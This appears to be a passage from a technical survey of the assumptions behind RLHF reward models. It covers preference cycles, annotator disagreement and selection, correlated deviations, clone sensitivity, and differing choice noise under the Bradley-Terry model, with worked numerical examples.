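Pooling can also produce preferences that no individual has. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every response wins half its comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, when annotators actually split two to one.

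Replacing human annotators with one language model doesn't guarantee that the labels all reflect the same utility function. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model whose choices look circular may be switching between several coherent preference orderings.

How often cycles appear depends on how similar people's rankings are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under an assumption about how rankings are distributed, that the probability of a cycle among three responses exceeds a fixed constant. The probability of at least one cycle then grows with the number of responses, because each separate group of three is another chance for one to occur. If three annotators each rank responses at random, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. With 30 responses, which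 contain ten separate groups of three, the chance of at least one cycle is above 43%. Real annotators share many tastes, so cycles are rarer than this for ordinary prompts.

A cycle proves that no single score can explain the pooled choices, but the absence of cycles doesn't prove that everyone has the same utility. Pukdee and colleagues show that some Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled shares exactly if and only if those shares could come from drawing the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response, independently, from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of how often it is drawn as chosen divided by how often it is drawn as rejected. This condition concerns the pattern of wins and losses, so a population that disagrees sharply can satisfy it, as the 70/30 population does.

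### Testing with repeated labels

A direct test compares how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. Let p_i be the probability that person i chooses the first response of a pair. If person i judges the pair twice, and the two judgements are independent, they match with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)². Two different people match less often whenever their probabilities differ. Averaged over the population,

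(agreement with oneself) − (agreement with another person) = 2·Var(p_i)

If everyone has the same utility and the same noise function, the variance in choice probability across people is zero, so people match a stranger's choice as often as they repeat their own. In the 70/30 population with a loss of 4, people would repeat their own choice 71% of the time but match a stranger's only 50% of the time.

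Different rates show that people differ, but not necessarily in utility. A careful annotator and a distracted one have different p_i even if they want the same thing. The clearest evidence against identical utility is people reliably making opposite choices, because under order-preserving noise, the response a person reliably chooses is the one they value more.

To tell whether annotators have different utilities, we need to compare how often they disagree with each other and how often each contradicts their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want a language model to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants judged some pairs of responses again after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly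 better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about ten points. Taken at face value, it matches the rate for someone who chooses the response they favour 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical utilities and that much noise would also agree only 68% of the time. A third of the paired labels in a dataset could therefore conflict even if all the annotators had the same utility.

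Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think developers have neglected this possibility. They draw on survey research dating back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same question almost at random when asked again months later. In two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, they removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent. This reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators had only been adding balanced noise, removing them should have made much less difference. But removing them may also have changed whose tastes the data represent, so the new average isn't necessarily closer to the population's.

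Repeated labels can also make a difference in interpretation look like a difference in utility. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both will repeat their own choices and disagree with each other, though they might agree completely if the instructions told them which quality to judge. Researchers can separate the two cases by asking annotators to explain their choices, or by rewriting the instructions and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks.

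### Testing with a model for each annotator

Most datasets lack repeated labels, but some record who made each choice. With those, a developer can fit a separate model to each annotator and check whether it predicts that person's choices better than another annotator's model does. If everyone has the same utility and noise function, both models should predict equally well.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applies this idea by showing language models a few of one annotator's judgements and asking them to predict that annotator's next one. With eight examples, the predictions matched the annotator's own labels 50.1% of the time for harmlessness and 52.5% for helpfulness, compared with 46.0% and 48.3% when the examples came from other annotators. The gap of about four points suggests that annotators differ, but these predictors are weak, and a better one might reveal larger differences.

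In the same study, the majority label of three annotators matched an individual's label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. Each individual is one of the three, so even a two-to-one split counts as 67% agreement. If all three annotators count equally, these rates imply that they were unanimous on only about 39% of the harmlessness items and 30% of the helpfulness items. The calculation excludes items on which all three gave different labels, so unanimity was rarer still across the full set. The disagreement includes choice noise as well as stable differences between annotators.

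*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well general reward models predict the preferences of specific users. Accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 75.0% depending on the model and the subject, so a single score for all users got at least a quarter of these preferences wrong. Larger models weren't reliably better. In art and entertainment, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 63.2%, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 66.0%. The benchmark deliberately selects personal preferences, so it can't show how common they are.

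### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) for data that doesn't identify annotators. DPL gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. A wide distribution means that hidden context matters a great deal for that response. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

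In the simpler version, the network outputs two numbers for each response a, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and treats utility as normally distributed. The predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as in the standard fit. Another version, which the researchers call categorical, places probabilities on ten evenly spaced utility values and so doesn't assume a normal shape.

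The first test of DPL used artificial data in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, it is either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the average is still a. The standard reward model followed the Borda score and underrated the responses above 0.8. Calculated from its definition, the Borda score is about 0.50 for a response at 0.9 and 0.85 for one at 0.75. DPL correctly gave the responses above 0.8 a high variance.

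To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers compute

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

This is the fraction of the variation in utility that the responses themselves account for, and the remainder comes from hidden context. They trained models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one:

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
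|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² drops when the data mix two objectives. DPL detected this conflict without being told which objective each label followed, but the researchers first had to make the conflict stronger. In the original data, the prompts revealed the objective, because harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels. The researchers therefore used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to relabel half the comparisons by the opposite objective. The figure of 0.53 describes this altered dataset and doesn't measure how much ordinary annotators disagree.

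The r² values also have no absolute meaning, since the same harmlessness data gives 0.77 or 0.53 depending on the version of the method. Ordinary choice noise widens the distributions too, so r² would fall below 1 even in a population with identical utilities. r² is most useful for comparing datasets with the same version of the method, or for picking out individual responses to examine more closely.

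DPL doesn't recover the average either. In the 70/30 example, to fit a share of 51.7%, it must give the response a higher mean than its alternative, whatever the variances, because Φ exceeds one half only for positive values. DPL can detect that something is hidden, but the difference between the means still has the wrong sign.

The researchers use the distributions to score responses cautiously. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its categorical distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This score protects against responses that some people strongly dislike, but it is deliberately pessimistic, so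 it differs from average utility.

### How much people disagree

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent measurement, a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. Three of the four were hand-picked to differ in values, for example a religious answer, a secular one and a balanced one. The researchers then placed each person on two scales used in international values surveys, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

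In every country, most people clustered around the balanced middle, but substantial numbers fell clearly into each of the four corners. People therefore disagree within countries as well as between them, so a separate reward model for each country would still pool people who want different things. Some of the spread must be noise, since each person's position is based on at most 20 choices. And because the researchers designed the responses to bring out differences in values, the results show how far people can disagree but not how often they disagree on typical training data.

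Typical training data may hide the disagreement. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and found that in English their answers leaned consistently towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four answers sampled from one model included none on the traditional side, or none on the security side. Annotators who see four similar answers have no chance to show that they would disagree about a different one. High agreement on such data is therefore weak evidence of agreement on responses that differ more, including any that the policy later learns to write.

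Many datasets can't show disagreement between annotators. HH-RLHF and PRISM, for example, have only one annotator per prompt, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts. Developers can use these prompts to measure how people split on the same question, but they still need repeated judgements to separate stable differences from noise.

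People disagree about more than values. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples from two datasets with several labels for each pair of responses. It found that people disagreed about length, formatting, matters of taste and whether the model should have refused, and even about which of two refusals was better. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about answers tailored to a particular user, and that reward models' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings. The reward models were small, but much stronger language models used as judges did about equally well, so size alone probably doesn't explain the low correlation.

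### Where people largely agree

On many other tasks, the assumption looks reasonable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 responses and found an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, with none below 0.939. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two responses they preferred, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Even Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt many recorded preferences, accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

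The correlation of 0.967 makes large differences in taste implausible for those responses. But a correlation that high is easier to get if the responses range from very good to very bad, and a policy late in training produces mostly good ones. People can agree about which answers are wrong and still prefer different correct ones.

Even with an agreement rate of 80%, the response most annotators prefer can have lower average utility. If annotators split the same way on every pair of responses and ties were rare, 80% agreement would correspond to a majority of about 89%. The average would then favour the minority's response only if each dissenter lost more than about eight times what each member of the majority gained. Such a ratio is hard to imagine for tone or formatting, but not for an answer about medication or about a grant that decides whether someone can attend college.

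*TaP* also found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, well above the human rate. A developer who replaces human annotators with such judges will get more consistent labels and a better fit. But the people who use the system will disagree as much as before, and the dataset will no longer show it.

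## Assumption two: deviations average to zero and are independent

When people want different things, a single score can still rank responses by average utility if their deviations average to zero across the labelers and are independent of each other.

### The panel's average and the population's

Deviations average to zero over the target population by definition, but the annotators may be a different mix of people. If b(y) is the annotators' average deviation on response y, even a method that recovered their average utility perfectly would return ū(y) + b(y), so the gap between responses y and y′ would be off by b(y) − b(y′). This error is zero if the annotators value every response more than the public does by the same amount. It is not zero if they like one of the two responses more than the public does and the other less.

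In the college example, where mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 10 to low-income students and −1 to the rest, the population's average gain is 1.2. If low-income students make up only 5% of the panel, the panel's average is −0.45. The sign is wrong whenever their share of the panel is below one in eleven. Fitting the reward model more accurately can't correct this, because the panel's true average is negative.

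### Who labels

Developers seldom publish what outsiders need to estimate b(y). *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic data as detailed as PRISM's. It uses that data to compare models trained on preferences from all of PRISM's raters, from a subset representative of the United States, and from panels chosen by lot (sortition). If models trained on different panels differ by more than chance would explain, b(y) can't be zero for all of those panels.

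*HPSv3* (2025), which collects preferences between generated images, reports that 56% of its annotators are women and 89% are between 18 and 40. It presents their age as an advantage, on the grounds that young people know current fashions. That is reasonable if the target population is fashion-conscious consumers, but if it is the general public, people over 40 are underrepresented, since they make up at most 11% of the panel.

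Even if a panel of annotators is representative of the population, its pooled labels may not be, because some annotators contribute many more labels than others. Zhang and colleagues hired annotators for Community Alignment through a data-labelling platform. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so a pooled fit gives the busiest annotator more than nine times the weight of the median one.

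*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and warns that a narrow or opaque choice of annotators can amplify bias in the models trained on it. Survey researchers often match their samples to the population on traits such as age and sex. Matching annotators this way makes b(y) zero only if the annotators in each group have the same average preferences as the rest of that group. People who sign up for paid labelling may well differ from others of the same age and income, for instance in their patience with long answers.

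Some evidence suggests that demographics matter little for certain judgements. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators judged which of two actions was preferable in each of roughly 2,300 scenarios. The rate at which they favoured actions showing a given trait was consistent across every demographic group the researchers recorded, so an unbalanced panel may do little damage on questions like these. But the rates average over many scenarios, so two groups could have the same rate and still disagree about particular scenarios, whereas a reward model needs b(y) to be close to constant across responses.

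Screening can unbalance a carefully balanced panel of annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, its 2022 project to train language models to follow instructions. The researchers compared applicants' labels with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Suppose a company applies this cutoff strictly in the earlier 70/30 population, where the minority lose 4, and its researchers are among those who gain. If the two groups disagree on 40% of the test pairs and nobody makes mistakes, everyone in the minority scores 60% and fails. The remaining panel has an average utility of +1, while the population's average is −0.5.

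Anthropic's early work on Claude did not filter annotators by agreement. According to Coyne, the researchers chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and banned a small number whose work was very poor. This approach is less likely to exclude people with minority tastes, but people who write sophisticated dialogues may also prefer sophisticated answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the inconsistency in their data as directionally biased. The inconsistent annotators leaned one way, so removing them for carelessness shifted the panel's average as well as making it less noisy.

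### Whose judgement the labels represent

OpenAI's researchers wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Coyne quotes, that they were "aligning to our preferences". Their screening would have been a mistake if they had wanted to measure the public's average utility. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population.

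| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | Does agreement between annotators show quality? | Coyne's example of a suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Yes | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | No | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
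| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

It makes sense to interpret a reward model as a population's average utility only when annotators provide evidence about that population's preferences or act as its representatives. When annotators serve as an extension of the design team, the relevant population is that team, and a screened panel may represent it very well. For factual questions, such as those about drug interactions, a panel of pharmacists is better than a cross-section of the public, and the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's utility.

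The instructions have to match the annotators' role. If annotators are asked whether most people would find an answer offensive, they have to predict other people's reactions, so their choices no longer follow from their own utility gaps. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by telling participants to give their own opinion and ignore what the company or others might value. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that this leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. If annotators interpret the instructions differently, averaging across the pool combines answers to different questions.

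Coyne thinks the public should decide only some questions. For matters of style, Coyne favours extension, because a developer has a reputation at stake in how its product talks. Extension also makes clear who is responsible when the system causes harm. For political controversies, Coyne prefers authority, because otherwise a few arbitrary designers decide for everyone. Even there, using a representative panel does not justify averaging utilities, since Coyne takes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreement. Coyne objects most to a company that claims to defer to its annotators while selecting them for agreement with its own staff, which makes it appear to have handed over responsibility that it has kept.

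### Annotators who deviate together

A panel recruited at random can still violate this assumption if its members influence each other or receive the same guidance. InstructGPT's annotators asked the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's had a Slack channel for hard cases. Such channels make labels more consistent, but they also push everyone's deviations in the same direction.

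Let each deviation have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between any two annotators' deviations. The variance of the average over n annotators is

(s²/n)·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If annotators' deviations are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance of the panel's average is s²/n. If the deviations are correlated, the panel is only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. For 40 annotators and a correlation of 0.2, this is 40/8.8, or about 4.5 people. If individual deviations have a standard deviation of 1, the panel's average is typically off by 0.47, whereas the average of 40 independent people would typically be off by 0.16.

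Hiring more people barely helps when their deviations are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, 4,000 annotators are worth slightly less than five independent ones. This is because each person's deviation is the sum of a part c that everyone on the panel shares and a part of their own. A larger panel averages away the personal parts but leaves c, which for any particular panel is the bias b(y).

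A developer can't detect c from one panel's data, because all the panel's members share it and it looks like agreement. The developer can look for it by having a second panel, recruited and trained separately, judge the same pairs. Two separate panels of 20 are equivalent to about 8.3 independent people, compared with 4.5 for one panel of 40. This works only if the panels have nothing else in common. If the same researcher writes the instructions for both, they may share an error.

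### When independent deviations preserve the order

Independence between annotators determines how well a panel estimates the population. Even if every member of the public labeled every pair, independence between responses could still fail, because it is a property of the population itself.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the main positive result for people who choose without noise. Let ε(a) be the deviation for response a, which varies from person to person. Suppose that the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the difference between two deviations can be arbitrarily small, as it can for uniform or normal distributions. Then

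r(a) > r(b) exactly when ū(a) > ū(b)

The proof compares Borda scores, which determine the order of the fitted scores. Suppose a has higher average utility than b. Against any third response c, a wins when ū(a) + ε(a) exceeds ū(c) + ε(c), and b wins when ū(b) + ε(b) does. Since ε(a) and ε(b) have the same distribution and ū(a) is higher than ū(b), a beats c at least as often as b does. In direct comparisons, a beats b more than half the time, because ū(a) is higher and the difference between their deviations is as likely to be positive as negative. Summing these win rates gives a the higher Borda score.

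Independence is a strong assumption. It requires that a person's deviation on one response not help predict their deviation on another. Anyone who likes short answers more than average violates it, because their deviations are positive for all short answers.

### Responses that divide people more than others

Siththaranjan and colleagues built an artificial test for distributional preference learning that shows the effect unequal spread can have. Responses are numbered from 0 to 1, and everyone values a response a below 0.8 at a. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value it at 2a and the other half at 0.

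The response at 1 has the highest average utility. For the lucky half, it is worth 2 and beats every other response. For the other half, it is worth 0, so it loses to every response below 0.8 and ties with the fifth of responses above 0.8. Its Borda score is ½·1 + ½·0.1 = 0.55. The response at 0.79 beats 79% of the others for the lucky half and 99% for the other half, so its Borda score is 0.89. A standard reward model therefore scores it well above the response at 1, which is better on average. The response at 1 only ties with a response that is worth 0.45 to everybody.

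Independence also fails in this test, because the same people benefit from every response above 0.8. But the error would remain if each response had its own coin toss, with the two Borda scores at 0.525 and 0.89. Responses above 0.8 lose because a win by a wide margin counts the same as a narrow one, and people who get nothing from a response rank it last.

The reward model can get the order wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed the three-response example in the previous section, where the reward model ranks B above A, to show this. The Borda score adds up the sizes of majorities, which depend on how much people disagree as well as on the gap in average utility. A's average utility is 4 higher than C's, but people choose A over C only 60% of the time, because A's utility has a standard deviation of 4.9. B's average utility is only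 0.8 higher than C's, but people choose B over C 90% of the time, because they hardly differ about either response.

Developers could help here by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, even though this discards information. The fit would then follow the rule that Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, which is the right order. The same step would not help with the 70/30 population, where the majority favours the response with the lower average.

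### Responses that resemble each other

Correlation between responses can make the reward model rank them in a different order from their average utilities, even when the deviations have the same spread for every response. Suppose responses A, B and C have average utilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the deviations for each are normal with a standard deviation of 1. C is a clumsier version of B, so people who like one tend to like the other, and the deviations for B and C have a correlation of 0.95. A is a different kind of answer, and its deviations are independent of those for B and C. Each person always chooses the response that has the higher utility for them.

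A beats B 58% of the time and C 71% of the time. B beats C 94% of the time, since nearly everyone recognizes B as the better version of the same answer. On average, B wins 68% of its comparisons and A wins 65%, so the reward model ranks B first. A developer could therefore promote an answer by adding a slightly worse version of it to the pool.

Exact or near copies of an answer, called clones in the voting literature, can also change the order, as paraphrases of B did in the previous section's example. According to Halpern and colleagues, the number of variants of each answer in the data depends on sampling and filtering, and has little to do with what people want.

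Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is sensitive to clones. Their example has three kinds of people and Bradley-Terry choices. The first kind, 40% of the population, values responses A, B and C at 4.6, 2.3 and 0. Another 30% value them at 2.3, 0 and 4.6, and the last 30% at 0, 4.6 and 2.3. Now add an exact copy of C to the pool. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, the Borda scores change as follows:

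| Response | Average utility | Borda score without the copy | Borda score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.53 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| B | 2.30 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| C | 2.07 | 0.470 | 0.478 |

The reward model ranks the three responses by average utility until the copy of C is added. B then comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. People choose C over A slightly more than half the time, but they choose B over C 64% of the time, so a second C adds a likely loss for A and a likely win for B.

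### A fit that discounts near-copies

Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight w(y) is the fraction of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. They multiply each pair's term in the loss by w(y)·w(y′).

Their example has responses at three corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change.

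The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. In the example with three kinds of people, splitting C's weight between C and its copy restores the scores of 0.530, 0.500 and 0.470. The researchers prove that adding a close enough copy changes the scores by as little as one likes if each person's utility changes only gradually between neighbouring points of the space.

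They tried both fits on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. After standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art scored highest instead. With the weighted fit, each topic's score was roughly the same with and without the copies. The researchers chose this case to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

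As Halpern and colleagues observe, the correction replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when two responses are close. Software usually measures closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes from the text. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "This drug is unsafe in pregnancy" share almost all their words and may have similar embeddings, but readers value them differently.

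Weighting also doesn't turn the scores into average utilities, because very different populations can produce the same choices. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any fitting method and any size of error, there is a population of just two people for which the method's scores are wrong by that amount.

### Choices among three or more responses

Some interfaces show several responses and record which one the person picks. The Bradley-Terry model extends to this case by making the probability of picking y proportional to exp(r(y)). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF and IIA* that this formula describes a population whose members each add an independent Gumbel deviation to a shared score, so using it assumes that deviations are independent.

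The formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the probabilities of picking two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. If "feline" is added, the formula predicts a third for each word. But "dog" would actually keep its half, and the cat lovers would divide between "cat" and "feline". Each person's deviations for those two words are identical, so the independence assumption fails completely.

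This problem largely doesn't affect fits to pairs, but fits to choices from larger sets can reverse the scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and everyone picks a favorite from two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the two popular answers, so each gets 30%, while the third gets 40%. The fit then scores the less popular kind higher by ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29. With only one answer of each kind, the fit correctly scores the popular one higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

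Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more fully. Simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw. A reward model trained on pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. Another, trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, predicted fewer than half, because it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. In its training sets, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

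Such data arises naturally when a language model suggests several replies to a customer-service worker, who sends one of them. Converting each pick into pairs, with the chosen reply beating each of the others, does not solve the problem. In the 60/40 example, people pick each popular answer 30% of the time and the less popular one 40% of the time. A pick of one popular answer records no comparison between the other popular answer and the less popular one. Each popular answer therefore wins only 43% of its recorded comparisons with the less popular one. Asking people to rank all three answers fixes this, because every ranking covers every pair, and 60% of people rank both popular answers above the less popular one.

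## Assumption three: everyone's choices carry the same noise function

The Bradley-Terry model measures utility in units of choice noise. A score gap of 1 therefore means the same amount of utility for two people only if their choices are equally noisy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the standard fit assumes the random part of every comparison comes from one standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and the responses.

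### Decisiveness and strength of preference

Suppose that person i chooses the first of two responses with probability σ(γ_i·g_i), where g_i is the difference in utility between the responses for that person, and γ_i is their decisiveness, which is high for someone whose choices follow closely from their preferences. Choices reveal only the product of γ_i and g_i. A careful annotator with a gap of ⅓ and a decisiveness of 3 picks the response they prefer 73% of the time, and so does a careless one with a gap of 2 and a decisiveness of 0.5. Showing either annotator the same pair a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would not separate decisiveness from the utility gap.

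A person can have low decisiveness without being careless. Economists call decisiveness "scale". *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) defines differences in scale as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the researcher's model, relative to factors inside it. If an annotator cares about sentence rhythm and the reward model can't detect it, that annotator's choices look random.

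Suppose half the panel gains 1 from a response and has a decisiveness of 0.5, while the other half loses 1 and has a decisiveness of 3. The average gap is 0. The share of choices in favour of the response is

½·σ(0.5) + ½·σ(−3) ≈ 33.5%

and the fitted score gap is ln(0.335/0.665) ≈ −0.69. The response gets a negative score only because the people who dislike it choose more consistently.

Asking each person repeatedly would show how often they pick the response, but here that would not determine even the sign of the average gap. Half the panel would pick it 62% of the time and the other half 5%. If everyone's decisiveness is 1, these rates imply gaps of +0.5 and −3, which average −1.25. If the first half's decisiveness is 0.25 and the second half's is 3, the gaps are +2 and −1, which average +0.5.

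Differences in decisiveness do much less harm when they are unrelated to what people want. If half of the decisive people and half of the indecisive people liked the response, the share would be exactly 50%. If everyone had the same utility, the share for a pair with gap Δ would be the average of σ(γ_i·Δ), which is the same rising curve for every pair, so the responses would still be ranked correctly. The error in the example arises because the more decisive people also have different tastes. This could easily happen on a panel that mixes specialists with laypeople, since specialists may spot differences more reliably and prefer more technical answers.

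### How the fit weights people

The standard fit weights people's utilities by the variance of their choices, a result that Aouad and colleagues derive as follows. Let X be the difference in features between two responses, and let t_i be a list of numbers for how much person i values each feature, so that the person's utility gap is X·t_i. The fitted values t̂ make the predicted choices match the actual ones, feature by feature:

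E[σ(X·t̂)X] = E_i E[σ(X·t_i)X]

If X is normally distributed around zero, an identity known as Stein's lemma turns E[σ(X·t)X] into Σ·t·E[σ′(X·t)], where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. Cancelling Σ from both sides leaves

w(t̂)·t̂ = E_i[w(t_i)·t_i], with w(t) = E[σ′(X·t)]

Here σ′(g) = σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) is the variance of a choice with gap g, so w(t_i) is the variance of person i's choices, averaged over pairs.

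Aouad and colleagues then mistakenly state that w(t)·t tends to zero as preferences grow stronger, and conclude that the fit ignores the people who care most. The weight does tend to zero, but the weight multiplied by the utility levels off. Let s be the standard deviation of a person's gaps across pairs. Since σ′ is a narrow bump with an area of 1, when s is large, w is close to the height of the normal density at zero, 1/(s√(2π)). Multiplying by s gives 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

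| Typical size of a person's gaps (s) | Weight (w) | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

The fit therefore caps the influence of strong preferences. Someone whose utility gaps are typically 100 has about twice the influence of someone whose gaps are typically 1, whereas in an average of utilities they would have 100 times the influence. In the population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose, raising the loss from 10 to 100 leaves the score at +0.05. The minority still lowers the score, which would be +1 if the fit ignored them.

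Decisiveness affects the weights in the same way as strength of preference, because the fit depends only on their product. For mild preferences, w is close to ¼, so tripling a person's decisiveness almost triples their influence. For someone whose gaps have a typical size of 3, tripling decisiveness increases influence by only about 14%.

To see how much the reweighting matters, Aouad and colleagues simulated a population of 200 personas. Each was a language model prompted with one real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. The personas gave the probability that they would prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The standard fit's estimate of average tastes pointed 63° away from the true average and disagreed with it on about 12% of pairs. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the personas' deviations by twelve, the angle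 rose to 74° and the disagreement to 18%. Part of this error comes from training on a limited number of choices.

The simulation itself assumes shared noise. The researchers used the same logistic curve to convert every persona's probabilities into utilities. A persona that gives more extreme probabilities therefore counts as caring more, although it might only be more decisive. If the personas do differ in decisiveness, the average that the researchers treated as true is inaccurate.

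### A wrong noise function that everyone shares

The reward model can rank responses correctly even if the noise function isn't logistic. As in the derivation from pooled shares, if every share is the same increasing function F of the average utility gap, the response with higher average utility wins a larger share against every competitor, so it has the higher Borda score and the higher reward score.

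The sizes of the gaps do depend on F. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models weak commitment in two ways: annotators may label at random part of the time, or they may have low decisiveness throughout. If everyone's decisiveness is 0.5, every score gap is half its true size, and the developer can compensate by doubling β, the strength of policy training. No choice of β can correct for random labelling. If everyone clicks at random on 20% of pairs, the share choosing the better response is 0.1 + 0.8·σ(g), where g is the true gap. Taken one pair at a time, true gaps of 1, 2 and 5 become score gaps of 0.78, 1.42 and 2.14, and no score gap can exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

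Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. A correct ranking is enough when a system writes several responses and returns the one with the highest score, but policy training with a penalty for drift also uses the size of the differences between scores.

### Noise that varies with the prompt or the pair

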